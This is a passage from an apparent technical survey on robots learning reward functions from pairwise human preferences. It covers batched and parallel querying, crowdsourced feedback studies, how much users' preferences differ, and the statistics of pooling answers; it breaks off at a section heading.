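In an illustrative example, a robot asks 150 questions in batches of k = 10. It needs 35 seconds to generate a batch, which is close to the time measured for Driver in 2024, and a person needs 15 seconds to answer a question.

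In a session of 15 rounds, one person spends 35 seconds waiting and 150 seconds answering in each round, so the session takes about 46 minutes. With ten people, each person answers one question at the same time as the others, so a round takes 35 + 15 = 50 seconds and the session takes 12.5 minutes.

| People | Seconds per round | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 46 |
| 2 | 110 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 24 |
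| 5 | 65 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 12.5 |

Ten people finish less than four times as fast as one person, because the robot still spends almost nine minutes generating questions. Six to nine people are no faster than five, because at least one of them still has to answer two questions in each round.

Answering in parallel shortens the session but takes more of people's time in total. Each of the ten people answers questions for less than four minutes and waits for almost nine. Together they spend 125 minutes in the session, compared with 46 for one person working alone. The waiting may be fine if they can do something else between questions.

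A robot that asked one question at a time, and computed for the same 35 seconds before each, would need 125 minutes to ask 150 questions. It would probably need fewer questions, but it could ask only 55 in 46 minutes and only 15 in 12.5 minutes. To match the batch robot with a group of ten, it would have to learn as much from 15 answers as the batch robot learns from 150.

If the robot's computation took one second instead of 35, one person could answer 150 single questions in 40 minutes, and batches would save that person only about two minutes. Ten people answering in batches would finish in four minutes, more than nine times as fast as one person.

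### More people than questions

With 20 people and ten questions per batch, half the group is idle. The simplest fix is a batch of 20. If generating it still takes 35 seconds, the group saves time as long as the larger batches don't double the number of questions the robot needs. The robot can also give the same question to two people, which helps it catch mistakes but adds less new information than a good second question would.

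To keep every worker busy, Haas and colleagues' program chose k questions carefully and gave the spare workers random ones. They tested this on live workers labelling handwritten digits and pictures of birds and aeroplanes. On the bird and aeroplane pictures, the mixed approach reached 85% accuracy 1.2 times as fast as careful selection alone and 1.6 times as fast as random selection alone. On the digits, it reached 70% accuracy 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast, respectively. A robot could do the same with preference queries, since it usually learns more from a random question than from none.

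### Waiting for the slowest person

A round ends only when the last answer arrives. If one of the ten people in the timing example takes 60 seconds per answer instead of 15, every round takes 95 seconds and the session takes about 24 minutes. Three people working at normal speed would finish just as soon.

This can happen even if nobody is slow all the time. If each person has a one-in-ten chance of being distracted during a question, at least one person will be distracted in about 65% of rounds with ten people, and the risk grows with the size of the group.

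People working online can cause long delays. In one project that Haas and colleagues studied, workers labelled summaries of medical papers. The fastest worker averaged 28.5 seconds per task and the median worker four minutes, but the slowest tasks took up to about a thousand times as long as the median. People in a laboratory with a robot would surely be more reliable, but the robot would still have to wait for the slowest of them.

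Haas and colleagues gave unfinished tasks to available workers and kept whichever answer came first. Batches finished 2.5 to 5 times as fast, at one to two times the cost. They also replaced workers who were slow on average, which made the more complex tasks up to 1.8 times as fast.

These remedies suit image labels better than preferences. A picture of a seven has the same correct label whoever looks at it, so it doesn't matter much who answers first. But two people may honestly disagree about how fast a robot should move. If the robot keeps only the first answer, or drops slow people from the group, it will learn mostly what quick people want, which does no harm if everyone wants the same thing.

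### Handing out questions as people finish

Under asynchronous assignment, each person gets a new question as soon as they finish the last one, without waiting for the rest of the group. The idea is well developed in Bayesian optimisation, where a program searches for the best setting of something that takes a lot of time or resources to test, using earlier results to choose the next test. *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation* (2019) compares asynchronous assignment with waiting for full batches on a large set of test functions. Asynchronous assignment did about as well, and with the paper's own selection methods it often did better, especially when batches were large. *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) cites earlier work in which an asynchronous method beat both the batch and one-at-a-time versions. The workers in this research are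 computers running tests, so the results don't show how well the approach works with people.

In the timing example with one slow person, the answering itself takes 15 minutes if everyone waits for that person in every round. If new questions were always ready, the group could give 150 answers in a little over four minutes.

The robot has to take into account the questions people are still answering, or it may give two people nearly the same one. In Bayesian optimisation, the program averages over the likely results of tests that are still running. The DPP method could probably account for these questions with a small change, by starting its step-by-step search with the nine that other people are still answering and adding a tenth.

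Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Ten people who each take 15 seconds to answer need a new question every 1.5 seconds on average, but the robot in the timing example needs about half a minute to update its belief and score the pool. Haas and colleagues' system retrained continuously in the background and chose new questions with the latest finished model. That model was always slightly out of date, but they found this made no significant difference to learning. If the robot in the example prepared each batch while people answered the one before, ten people would finish in nine minutes instead of 12.5. Zhou and Biyik's quick update would also suit this arrangement, because it takes in one answer at a time.

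Asynchronous assignment also changes how many answers each person contributes. When everyone waits for the full batch, each of the ten people gives 15 of the 150 answers, but when nobody waits, the slow person gives only about four. As with keeping the first answer, this is harmless only if the slow person has the same preferences as everyone else.

### Has anyone tested this with people?

Neither robot paper tests several people answering the same batch. Each paper's user study had ten participants, who each answered 150 questions per task, but the robot learned a separate set of weights for each person. These studies therefore show that batches work with real answers, but not how much time a group would save or how good the group's shared reward would be.

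Bıyık and Sadigh proposed parallel answering for when the robot does not need to learn about individuals. Biyik and colleagues limited it further, to people with the same or similar preferences. The timing argument is sound, since questions that are ready together can go to different people. But no later study seems to have measured the gain directly. Such a study would have to compare a group with a single person on the same task, measuring the time taken and how well the learned reward predicts each group member's new answers.

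In the closest result since then, Zhou and Biyik tested their method and four others on answers already collected from a crowd, and none of them predicted the answers well. They blame differences in what the people wanted, and they leave learning from mixed groups to future work. If they are right, a group can answer much faster than one person, but the robot can still learn a worse reward.

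## How has robot feedback been collected from many people in practice?

Researchers regularly collect comparisons of robot behaviour from groups of people and combine the answers, but they seldom choose the questions with the batch algorithms. Usually they record a set of clips, pair them at random or by a fixed rule, and tell people what to look for.

### Small groups watching recorded clips

In *PAWS* (2026), a study of robot learning from comparisons, ten people outside the author team judged a simulated robot pressing a button and opening a door. Each person compared 50 pairs of clips per task, for a total of 500 answers per task. They watched the two clips side by side, could play and pause each one, and picked the better one.

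*HumanTracker* (2026) collected preferences from six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics. They compared five-second clips of two control programs making a robot follow the same motion, judging balance, contact, stability and naturalness. Each of the six possible pairings of the four control programs got the same number of comparisons. The clips came from evenly spaced points in a long catalogue, so earlier answers did not affect which clips the researchers saw next.

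*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) used ten participants' comparisons of clips of a real robot to test whether its method produced better demonstrations than a person steering the robot remotely. For each of 11 tasks, the researchers randomly paired 15 clips from one method with 15 from the other, three times, for a total of 495 pairs. Participants answered on a scale from −100 to 100 to show how strongly they preferred a clip. They preferred the new method in about 70% of the comparisons.

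In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare clips separately on each aspect, such as speed or smoothness. Their reason was that if one clip is faster and the other is safer, a person may not know which is better overall. In a task where a real arm puts toast on a plate, annotators could name the aspects themselves. They compared 295 pairs of clips and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels. The robot trained on these answers succeeded in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 10% for one trained on about as many answers about overall preference.

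Two people with different priorities can still agree on which clip is faster, so pooling answers about single aspects should be safer than pooling answers about overall preference. The experiments don't test this. They also show little about how a varied group would answer, because the article credits the preference collection to three of its authors.

### Live robots in seven laboratories

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons of live robots from evaluators at seven universities. They wanted to rank seven policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All the laboratories used the same type of robot arm. The article credits 17 contributors with running evaluations and thanks five others for helping.

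An evaluator asked a central server for two policies, which it picked at random and did not identify. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction, and ran both policies from nearly the same starting position. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which one they preferred, and explained why. Evaluators worked whenever they liked, and together they made 612 comparisons.

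The simplest way to combine such answers is the logistic model, with the reward replaced by one number for each policy, called its ability. This ranks the policies, whereas a learned reward function could also score behaviour that nobody has compared. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for some tasks being harder than others and policies having different strengths. To check the result, they had evaluators run all seven policies on every task, for 4,284 runs, and ranked the policies by average progress. The ranking from pairwise preferences was closer to this reference ranking than one from a conventional evaluation on a fixed set of tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

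The reference ranking measures task progress, so this check can't show whether the evaluators had the same taste in how a robot should move. Taste did affect some answers. In about 67 of the 612 comparisons (11%), the preference did not match the progress scores, often because both policies had scored the same. One evaluator preferred the policy with more decisive motions, and another preferred the one that put an object down in a more natural place. Atreya and colleagues had let evaluators choose what to base their preferences on.

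*RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a similar comparison with videos from a simulator. Its evaluators also had to write down their reasons, and the researchers found that this made the answers more accurate.

### Crowds without robotics experience

The largest groups watched simulated robots. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people to compare pairs of clips on a web platform, typically 2,000 pairs per task. The clips showed walking robots, robot hands, simulated cars and video games. The workers were 18 to 45 years old and had varied jobs, but none had done research in robotics or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. Yuan and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each task on the pooled answers.

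A year earlier, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, recruited 109 unpaid volunteers from their collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers lived in 13 countries and could answer on a phone. For each answer, they compared two still images of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen and chose the one closer to the goal of opening a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet. They gave 2,678 answers, about 25 each.

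The robot pooled these answers to train one neural network, which estimated how far each situation was from the goal. It used the estimates only to decide where to explore next. The robot learned its movements from its own attempts, so a wrong answer could slow its learning but not teach it a wrong movement. Pooling answers is riskier when learning a reward function, because wrong or conflicting answers change what the robot tries to achieve.

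The robot also learned better from the 109 volunteers than from four annotators. Torne and colleagues suggest that more varied feedback does no harm, but the four annotators gave only 1,670 answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of extra data. The crowd judged only the simulated kitchen, and a single annotator answered the questions for the study's two real-robot tasks.

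Both projects build on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, in which contractors gave the answers. The paper estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The contractors therefore took about 3.6 seconds per answer, similar to the 2023 volunteers. The timing example in the previous section allowed 15 seconds, so with answers this quick, the robot's computing time would take up an even larger share of each round.

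The table compares the four projects in which people directly judged robot behaviour for learning or ranking, and for which the number of people and the size of the dataset are both known.

| Project | Who answered | Number of answers | What they saw | What the pooled answers produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PAWS* | 10 people outside the author team | 500 per task, two tasks | Pairs of simulated clips | One training set per task |
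| Atreya and colleagues | 22 named people at seven universities and their partners | 612 | Pairs of live robot runs | One ranking of seven policies |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 100 paid workers | Typically 2,000 per task | Pairs of simulated clips | One reward model per task |
| Torne and colleagues, 2023 | 109 volunteers | 2,678 | Pairs of simulated still images | One network to guide exploration |

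### How practice differs from the batch algorithms

The batch algorithms estimate a few weights on features that a designer has chosen, such as the four weights used for the simulated car in the batch experiments. Yuan and colleagues instead trained neural networks that compute a reward directly from the robot's states and actions, or from images. The 2026 reward model by Torne and colleagues starts from a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, a network trained on images and text.

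The model of how people answer stays almost the same. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for these methods, gives the usual version. The network scores every step of a clip, and the sum of these scores replaces the weighted sum of features in the logistic model. Training adjusts the network to make the observed answers more probable. Each answer adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the network assigned to it. If the network gives clip A a 0.77 probability of being chosen, the penalty is 0.26 if the person chooses A and 1.47 if they choose B.

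This produces a single network instead of a belief, so the program can't calculate information gain. One substitute is to train several networks on the same answers and ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Yuan and colleagues' platform offers this method, called disagreement sampling, which they credit to Christiano and colleagues.

Suppose three networks predict that a person will prefer clip A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance is 0.11, which is high, so the pair is worth asking about. If the program treated the three networks as equally likely hypotheses, the information gain would be 0.35 bits. For two identical clips, every network predicts 0.5, so the variance and the information gain are both zero. Disagreement sampling therefore avoids the main flaw of volume removal, but like greedy selection, it can fill a batch with nearly identical pairs.

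Many projects don't use earlier answers to choose the next question. RoboArena's server picks policies at random, and HumanTracker takes clips at regular intervals. Yuan and colleagues call random choice the most common baseline and cite earlier work in which it did about as well as active selection in many environments.

A random set of 2,000 questions is in effect one large batch, which any number of people can work on at the same time. Random questions may require more answers than carefully chosen ones, but researchers may not mind when each answer takes four seconds and costs less than a cent, as Christiano and colleagues estimated.

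In the 2023 kitchen project, the robot asked for 20 answers after every 50 attempts at the task, so later questions could show situations it had only just reached. If an annotator didn't respond within 30 seconds, the robot continued training. In a simpler test environment, asking more often let the robot learn from fewer attempts but required more answers. Torne and colleagues suggest asking often with a real robot, because its attempts take longer than people's answers.

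Recorded clips also make it easier to involve many people. A live robot can perform for only one evaluator or group at a time, and somebody has to reset the objects after each run. Researchers can show the same clip to any number of people and use it again years later. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), for example, reports tests on sets of 100 or 500 pairs that experts had labelled for two studies in 2023. However, someone watching a clip on a phone may judge speed or closeness differently from someone standing next to the arm, so their answers may not carry over to people who share a room with the robot.

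### Can a program answer the questions?

Some researchers have a vision-language model choose between the clips. Torne and colleagues cite such methods in their 2026 article but do not compare the models' answers with people's. Atreya and colleagues compared a vision-language model with a human expert, and the two agreed on 94.6% of 448 examples. But the model was sorting tasks into categories, such as opening a drawer or using a tool, so the result doesn't show that it could predict which of two robots a person would prefer.

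The evidence is better for simpler programs that always choose the clip with the higher hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues trained simulated robots on answers from such a program, on answers from their paid workers, and directly on the hand-written reward. The table gives average results for the learning algorithm that worked most consistently, with the simplest reward network they tried. The results are success rates for driving and, for the other tasks, scores on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

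| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Program's answers | Workers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Walking and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

The workers' answers led to clearly better driving than the program's answers, mainly because of one task, a left turn at a junction. On the other tasks, the workers' answers were about as useful as the program's or somewhat less so. The scores for those tasks come from the same hand-written reward that the program used to answer, which gives the program an advantage. If people like a way of walking that the reward doesn't measure, a robot that learns to walk that way doesn't score any higher for it.

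In the kitchen project, the volunteers' answers worked better than a program's. Torne and colleagues think people noticed things that their simple reward formula did not capture. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that programs and people often gave different answers.

Researchers can also avoid asking people by deriving comparisons from records of success and failure. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model trained partly on such comparisons, but calls the automatic labels in one of its source datasets quite noisy.

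A program can answer any number of questions in place of people at little expense, but it answers according to one set of preferences. Its answers may therefore fit a single reward function very well even if the people who will use the robot want different things.

### Making people agree

Many of these projects tell people how to judge. Yuan and colleagues gave their workers a list of rules for each task. In the driving tasks on a straight road, workers should choose a car that reaches the end over one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road over one that crashes or leaves it. If these rules don't decide the comparison and the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, workers should choose the faster car, even if they would personally prefer a slower ride.

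Workers also saw five examples with explanations by the researchers. The researchers mixed in questions that experts had already answered, and discarded labels from work that fell below a required accuracy. In a test on the left-turn task, agreement with the experts rose when workers saw the examples, and reached 98% when the researchers also filtered the labels.

That figure shows that people without training can reliably apply a written rule. It provides little evidence about whether they would want the same thing from a car they were riding in, because the instructions told them what to prefer and the filter removed answers that differed too much from the experts'. Pooling such data is reasonable because everyone is applying the same rule, but the resulting reward represents the preferences of whoever wrote the rule.

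The kitchen volunteers answered a similar kind of question. Whether a cabinet is closer to being open is mostly a matter of fact, so conflicting answers are more likely to be mistakes than differences in taste. The RoboArena evaluators had more freedom, but most were robotics researchers, who may have similar ideas about what makes a good robot.

### Who gave which answer?

To find out whether people disagree, researchers need to know which annotator gave each answer, and it helps if several annotators answer the same question. *HumanTracker* recorded who made each comparison and balanced its training and test sets across the six annotators.

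In the standard format that Yuan and colleagues describe, each answer contains the two clips and the preference, but no field for who gave it. The kitchen volunteers filled in a form about their age, country and education, but the formula for training the network uses only the two images, the goal and the answer. Once the answers are in this form, a researcher can't tell whether two conflicting answers came from two people or from one person who changed their mind.

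RoboArena's ranking model also has no term for the evaluator. It assumes that every comparison belongs to one of several hidden types of task, which it infers from the preferences alone. Each policy can be stronger on some types than on others. Atreya and colleagues interpret the types as differences between tasks, but they could also reflect differences between evaluators. If some evaluators liked fast robots and others liked careful ones, the model could put their comparisons into separate types without identifying the evaluators as the reason. Evaluators also chose their own tasks, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

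In *RobotAPO* (2026), two annotators independently looked for the most serious visible failure in each video, such as an impossible movement. The videos were computer-generated clips of robots, not recordings of real runs. A panel then decided 2,356 remaining cases, and the researchers ended up with 10,000 training samples. They used the second opinion to settle on one answer per video, and trained only on that answer.

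## What does it mean for users to share preferences, and how far do they?

A robot that pools answers from several people treats them as one person, which makes sense only if they want much the same thing. The two papers that proposed parallel answering for robots word this condition differently, and neither quantifies how much people's preferences may differ.

### One reward for a population, or one that everybody holds

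Bıyık and Sadigh wrote in 2018 that people can answer batches in parallel "if we are not interested in personalized data collection". They were considering a robot that learns the preferences of a population. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues asked for people "who share the same (or similar) preferences about how the task should be done".

Under the 2018 wording, people's preferences can differ. The robot tries to learn one reward that describes the group as a whole but need not fit each member, so it matters who answers the queries. A hospital that wants one delivery robot for all its wards would need answers from porters, nurses and patients in sensible proportions, because porters might want a faster robot than patients do.

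Under the 2024 wording, all users are assumed to have nearly the same reward in mind already, so each answer is evidence about the same weights w. If three porters agree on how a robot should move along their corridor, any of them can answer for the others, and it does no harm if one answers twice as many questions.

The robot does the same calculation for both aims, so the weights it learns don't reveal which kind of group they came from.

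### The pooled likelihood

Suppose person i answers question j. Let a_ij be +1 if they choose clip A and −1 if they choose clip B, and let ψ_ij be the difference between the two clips' feature vectors. Pooling gives all the answers together the probability

P(all answers | w) = ∏_i ∏_j 1 / [1 + exp(−β a_ij w · ψ_ij)]

The symbol ∏ multiplies the terms over every person and every question. Neither batch paper writes out this product, but their update rule computes it, with β = 1, when the answers come from several people.

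Neither the weights w nor the noise level β has an index i, so everyone has the same weights and is equally careful. The formula also multiplies the probabilities, which treats the answers as independent once w is known, so one answer gives no further clue about any other.

People's answers can be dependent even when their preferences are identical. Two people may discuss a clip before answering, or a poor camera angle may make a safe pass look like a near miss to everyone. A learning method that assumes independence then counts a mistake shared by ten people as ten separate pieces of evidence.

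The formula does not depend on who gave each answer. If a hurried person and a cautious person give opposite answers to the same question, the robot's belief shifts towards weights that rate the two clips as nearly equal, just as it would if one person had given both answers.

### Identical weights, different noise, nearby weights

In the strictest sense, people share preferences when they have identical weights and the same noise level. The pooled formula is then exactly right, and ten people's answers to 15 questions each are as informative as one person's answers to the same 150 questions.

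If the delivery robot measures only speed and clearance, two people who give those features identical weights may still disagree about which side it should pass them on, and their disagreement will look like noise in the data.

People whose weights point in the same direction may also differ in how carefully they answer. Since β and w appear in the formula only as a product, doubling the length of someone's weights has the same effect as doubling their β. Suppose one person has β = 1 and another has β = 3. On a close question with w · ψ = 0.3, the first chooses the better clip with probability 0.57 and the second with probability 0.71. On an easier one with w · ψ = 1.2, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.97. To match the average of the two people's probabilities, a single β would have to be about 2.0 on the close question and 1.6 on the easier one, so no single value fits both.

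This does fairly little damage, because both people lean towards the same clip on every question. If the questions are spread evenly, the pooled answers still give the right direction for w. The robot mainly loses efficiency, because it gives a careless answer as much weight as a careful one.

The "similar" preferences in the 2024 condition are a third case. People's weights point in slightly different directions, so the pooled formula is wrong for everyone, though perhaps only slightly.

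### Making "similar" precise

A hierarchical model, a standard tool in statistics, gives each person their own weights but ties them to a common centre:

w_i = μ + δ_i

Here μ is the centre of the group and δ_i is person i's departure from it. The departures follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ in every direction. If τ is zero, everyone has the same weights and the model reduces to pooling. If τ is very large, one person's answers are almost no help in predicting another's, and the robot has to learn each person's weights separately.

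For four features and a centre of length 1, a rough calculation gives a typical cosine score between two people of 1 / (1 + 3τ²). That is about 0.97 for τ = 0.1 and 0.79 for τ = 0.3.

The model can also show when people are similar enough to pool. Take a single weight, such as the weight on speed, and let s be the typical error in the robot's estimate when it uses only one person's answers. If the robot instead averages the estimates from n people and applies the average to each of them, the expected squared error is

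s²/n + τ²(1 − 1/n)

The first term falls as more people join, because their mistakes cancel out. The second comes from real differences between people and doesn't go away. Learning from one person alone gives an expected squared error of s², so pooling has a lower error exactly when τ is smaller than s, whatever the size of the group.

With ten people and τ = 0.2, pooling reduces the typical error from 0.3 to 0.21 if each person has answered only a few questions and s is 0.3. If each has answered many more and s has fallen to 0.1, pooling raises the error from 0.1 to 0.19. The people are equally similar in both cases, but pooling hurts in the second because the robot can already estimate each person's preferences accurately from their own answers.

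To fit such a model, the robot needs several answers from each person, along with the annotator identifiers that many datasets lack.

### How often do two similar people disagree?

A cosine score is easier to interpret when converted geometrically into a rate of disagreement. The figures here and in the next subsection are calculated from the answer model, not measured in people.

Suppose two people make no mistakes and the angle between their weight vectors is θ. Each prefers clip A whenever w · ψ is positive. In the plane that contains both weight vectors, each person's boundary between choosing A and choosing B is a straight line perpendicular to their weight vector, so the two boundaries also cross at angle θ.

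The people disagree only when ψ falls between the boundaries, in one of two opposite wedges. Each wedge has angle θ, so together they take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π. If ψ is equally likely to point in any direction, the share of questions on which they disagree is

2θ / 2π = θ / π

The result holds for any number of features because only the part of ψ in this plane affects whether they disagree, and that part is also equally likely to point in any direction.

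| Cosine score | Angle | Questions on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 14% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 20% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 30% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |

A score of 0.95 sounds close to perfect, yet two such people would differ on about one question in every batch of ten.

The hurried and cautious people in the delivery example have a cosine score of 0.6, so they disagree on about 30% of evenly spread questions. In half of these questions, one clip is faster and also has more clearance, and the two people always agree. In the other half, one clip is faster and the other has more clearance, and they disagree 59% of the time. In real tasks, moving faster often means leaving less clearance, so a robot may have to ask mostly about such trade-offs.

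People with different weights can still want the same behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot can move in three ways, with speed and clearance of (4, 1), (3.5, 3.5) or (1, 4). The hurried person gives these rewards of 3.9, 4.2 and 2.1, and the cautious person gives them 2.1, 4.2 and 3.9. Both like the middle option best, although they disagree about the other two. If these are the robot's only options, the two people's preferences are similar enough for it to serve both.

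### Why chosen questions bring out more disagreement

An active learner favours questions about two clips that its current estimate rates as nearly equal. If that estimate lies between two people's weights, these are also the questions they disagree on.

Suppose that two people have a cosine score of 0.95, the task has four features, and the robot's estimate is halfway between their weights. They disagree on 10% of all questions, but on 24% of those within 20 degrees of the boundary where the robot rates the options as tied, and on 46% of those within 10 degrees. On the boundary itself, they always disagree unless both of them also see a tie, because their weights tilt slightly in opposite directions from the estimate and that tilt decides each answer.

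The effect should be weaker at the start of a session. The robot's belief is still broad then, so many of the questions whose answers it can't predict are easy for a person. Later, the questions it is still unsure about are mostly close calls, which people answer inconsistently, so some of the extra disagreement will be random.

An agreement rate therefore means little without knowing how the questions were chosen. The same two people could agree on 90% of random questions but only about half of those asked late in an active session.

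### Ten people and two tasks

The user study in the batch papers gives some evidence of how similar people's preferences are. The ten participants, four women and six men aged 18 to 53, had never used either simulator. Each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about throwing, and the robot learned each person's weights separately.

In the Driver task, Biyik and colleagues told participants that the goal was safe and efficient driving. The weights learned for eight of the ten fitted ordinary driving. The researchers describe the users' preferences as very close, which they attribute to the task mostly modelling natural driving. After about 70 questions, the learned rewards produced safe and sensible driving.

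The other two participants differed over collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, while the second saw some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. The robot was also less certain about these two people's weights.

If the person who saw near misses thought the cars hadn't touched, they might have valued safety as much as the others but judged a different event from the one the simulator recorded. The robot learns only from choices, so it can't distinguish differences in people's preferences from differences in what they saw.

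In the Tosser task, the nearer basket was red and the further one was green. The researchers told participants that they could choose either basket as the target. The answers fell into four groups:

- One group aimed for the green basket but thought the red one was better than missing both.
- Three people preferred the red basket.
- Another group wanted the green basket so much that they preferred a long throw that missed to one that landed in the red basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the green one.
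- The last group resembled the first, but the robot was much less certain about their weights, because they didn't know how to judge throws that landed between the baskets.

About 100 questions were enough for the robot to learn reasonable throws.

The features may have shaped these groups. The features measured how far and how high the capsule went, how much it turned, and how close it landed to the nearest basket, but not which basket that was. The robot could therefore represent a preference for the green basket only as a preference for long throws, so someone who cared only about the green basket would look much like someone who liked long throws.

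The same ten people gave similar answers about driving but split into groups over throwing, so people can share preferences on one task but not on another. However, the researchers gave everyone the same goal for driving and left the goal open for throwing. To learn whether the instructions or the tasks caused the difference, they would have had to let some people judge the driving by their own standards.

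The study also can't show how common disagreement about driving is. Two people in ten differed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the share in a wider population. Both papers present the groups as plots of the learned weights and give no cosine scores between people, so readers can't place "very close" in the table above. The participants also didn't all answer the same questions, because each person's later batches depended on their earlier answers.

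Other researchers have also given people a common standard. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization*, ten participants received three criteria before they compared clips: whether the robot's behaviour was reasonable, whether its movement was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether the clip would make good training data. The participants had a clear overall favourite among the methods, but people can agree on that and still disagree about many individual pairs of clips.

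### Robots in the home

Answers vary much more when people are free to choose. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people how a companion robot should behave at home. In one example, the user is upset but busy with work, and the robot could offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. The researchers, all at Xdream Robotics, wrote 210 such scenarios. Most participants judged 40 of them, and each scenario received between 12 and 28 responses. For each scenario, participants marked each action as appropriate or not, then chose the one they liked best.

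On average, the most popular action in a scenario was the first choice of only 51.5% of people. Grouping the 18 possible actions into seven broad categories raised the figure to 63.9%. So some of the disagreement was between similar actions, but much of it was about what kind of action the robot should take.

These figures don't directly show how much people would agree when comparing two clips. People chose from about ten written options, which leaves far more room to disagree than a choice between two. Xu and colleagues also designed many of the scenarios to have several plausible answers, and they warn that the set doesn't represent ordinary life at home.

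People agreed more about what was acceptable than about what was best. In one scenario, the robot had a low battery and had to move in about 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 14 thought it appropriate for the robot to go to its charging dock, and 11 of the 16 who gave a valid first choice chose docking. Twelve people thought it appropriate for the robot to keep the user quiet company, but only one made that their first choice.

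A single behaviour can be tolerable to most people without being most people's favourite. Xu and colleagues tested this by having a language model answer in 16 personalities and taking the most common answer. That answer matched people's first choices 41% of the time and was an action they had marked as inappropriate about 12% of the time. For a shared robot, avoiding what people reject may be a more realistic aim than matching what they like best. An ordinary preference query doesn't help much with this, because it shows which clip a person prefers but not whether they find either acceptable.

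In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people judged the same 1,800 scenarios, each with a picture and five reasonable actions. They could select more than one action and chose 2.24 on average. The researchers found substantial differences between them, but had picked these ten from twenty volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed the most. A more typical group would probably agree more.

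They also compared all 45 pairs of participants to see whether similar people made similar choices. Pairs with similar trust in robots or openness to new experiences tended to agree more, while pairs with similar conscientiousness or extraversion tended to agree less. Because the pairs came from only ten people, they are weak evidence about any particular trait, but the mixed result suggests that a personality test may not be a reliable way to assemble a like-minded group.

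A general prediction also suited some of the ten participants better than others. The most accurate model that Zhang and colleagues tested without personal information scored 58 out of 100 for one participant and 73 for another. Part of this gap may come from how many actions each person selected, since a prediction is more likely to match one of several choices than a single one.

### How far do people agree with themselves?

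Low agreement between people doesn't prove that they want different things, because the same person may answer a question differently the second time. Xu and colleagues asked each participant one question twice. Of the 99 people with usable answers, 43 made the same first choice both times and 56 changed it.

The reported averages imply that two different people would make the same first choice between a quarter and a half of the time. People matched their own earlier choice 43% of the time, which is within that range, so they might disagree with each other hardly more often than they depart from their own earlier choices. Xu and colleagues caution that one repeated question per person can't distinguish inattention from a real change of mind.

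A similar result holds for robot trajectories. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people compared pairs of clips of a small wheeled robot driving around obstacles and past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times, once in virtual reality, once in a video from above, and once in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. Between any two views, people chose the same clip only 67% to 69% of the time.

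When people's answers differed between virtual reality and video, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on video, sometimes with the robot passing closer to the person. de Heuvel and colleagues then trained three robots, one for each view, on the pooled answers of all 31 people. The robot trained on answers from virtual reality stayed 1.33 metres from the person at its closest, on average, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on answers from the video from above. So two members of a group who want the same thing may answer differently if one uses a phone and the other wears a headset.

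The study can't be used to measure how often two people agreed, because each participant got their own selection of pairs. But we can roughly estimate how agreement would vary with the similarity of their weights. Suppose people match their own answers 68% of the time, and all mismatches are random errors that are equally likely on every question. Each answer is then wrong with probability 0.2, and two people with identical weights would also agree on 68% of questions. They would agree on 64% if their weights had a cosine score of 0.95, and on 61% if the score were 0.8.

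The difference between 68% and 64% is so small that researchers would need more than 2,500 comparisons of each kind to detect it reliably. An agreement rate of 64% could come from two people who want nearly the same thing and often make mistakes, or from two careful people with quite different preferences.

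## What does the robot learn when the users disagree?

If people want different things, a robot that pools their answers still fits a single w, the one that best predicts all the answers. That w might not match the preferences of anyone in the group, or the group's average.

### Where the estimate settles

Suppose every question compares two clips that differ by one unit of speed, so ψ = 1, and a share q of all answers favours the faster clip. For a given weight w, the model predicts a share p = 1 / [1 + exp(−w)]. The average penalty per answer is then

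penalty = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to w is p − q, so the penalty is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed one. Solving for w gives

w = ln[q / (1 − q)]

As the robot receives more answers, its belief concentrates around this value. In the examples below, β = 1 and weights can be any size, so a larger weight means both a stronger preference and more consistent answers.

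### Two opposite groups

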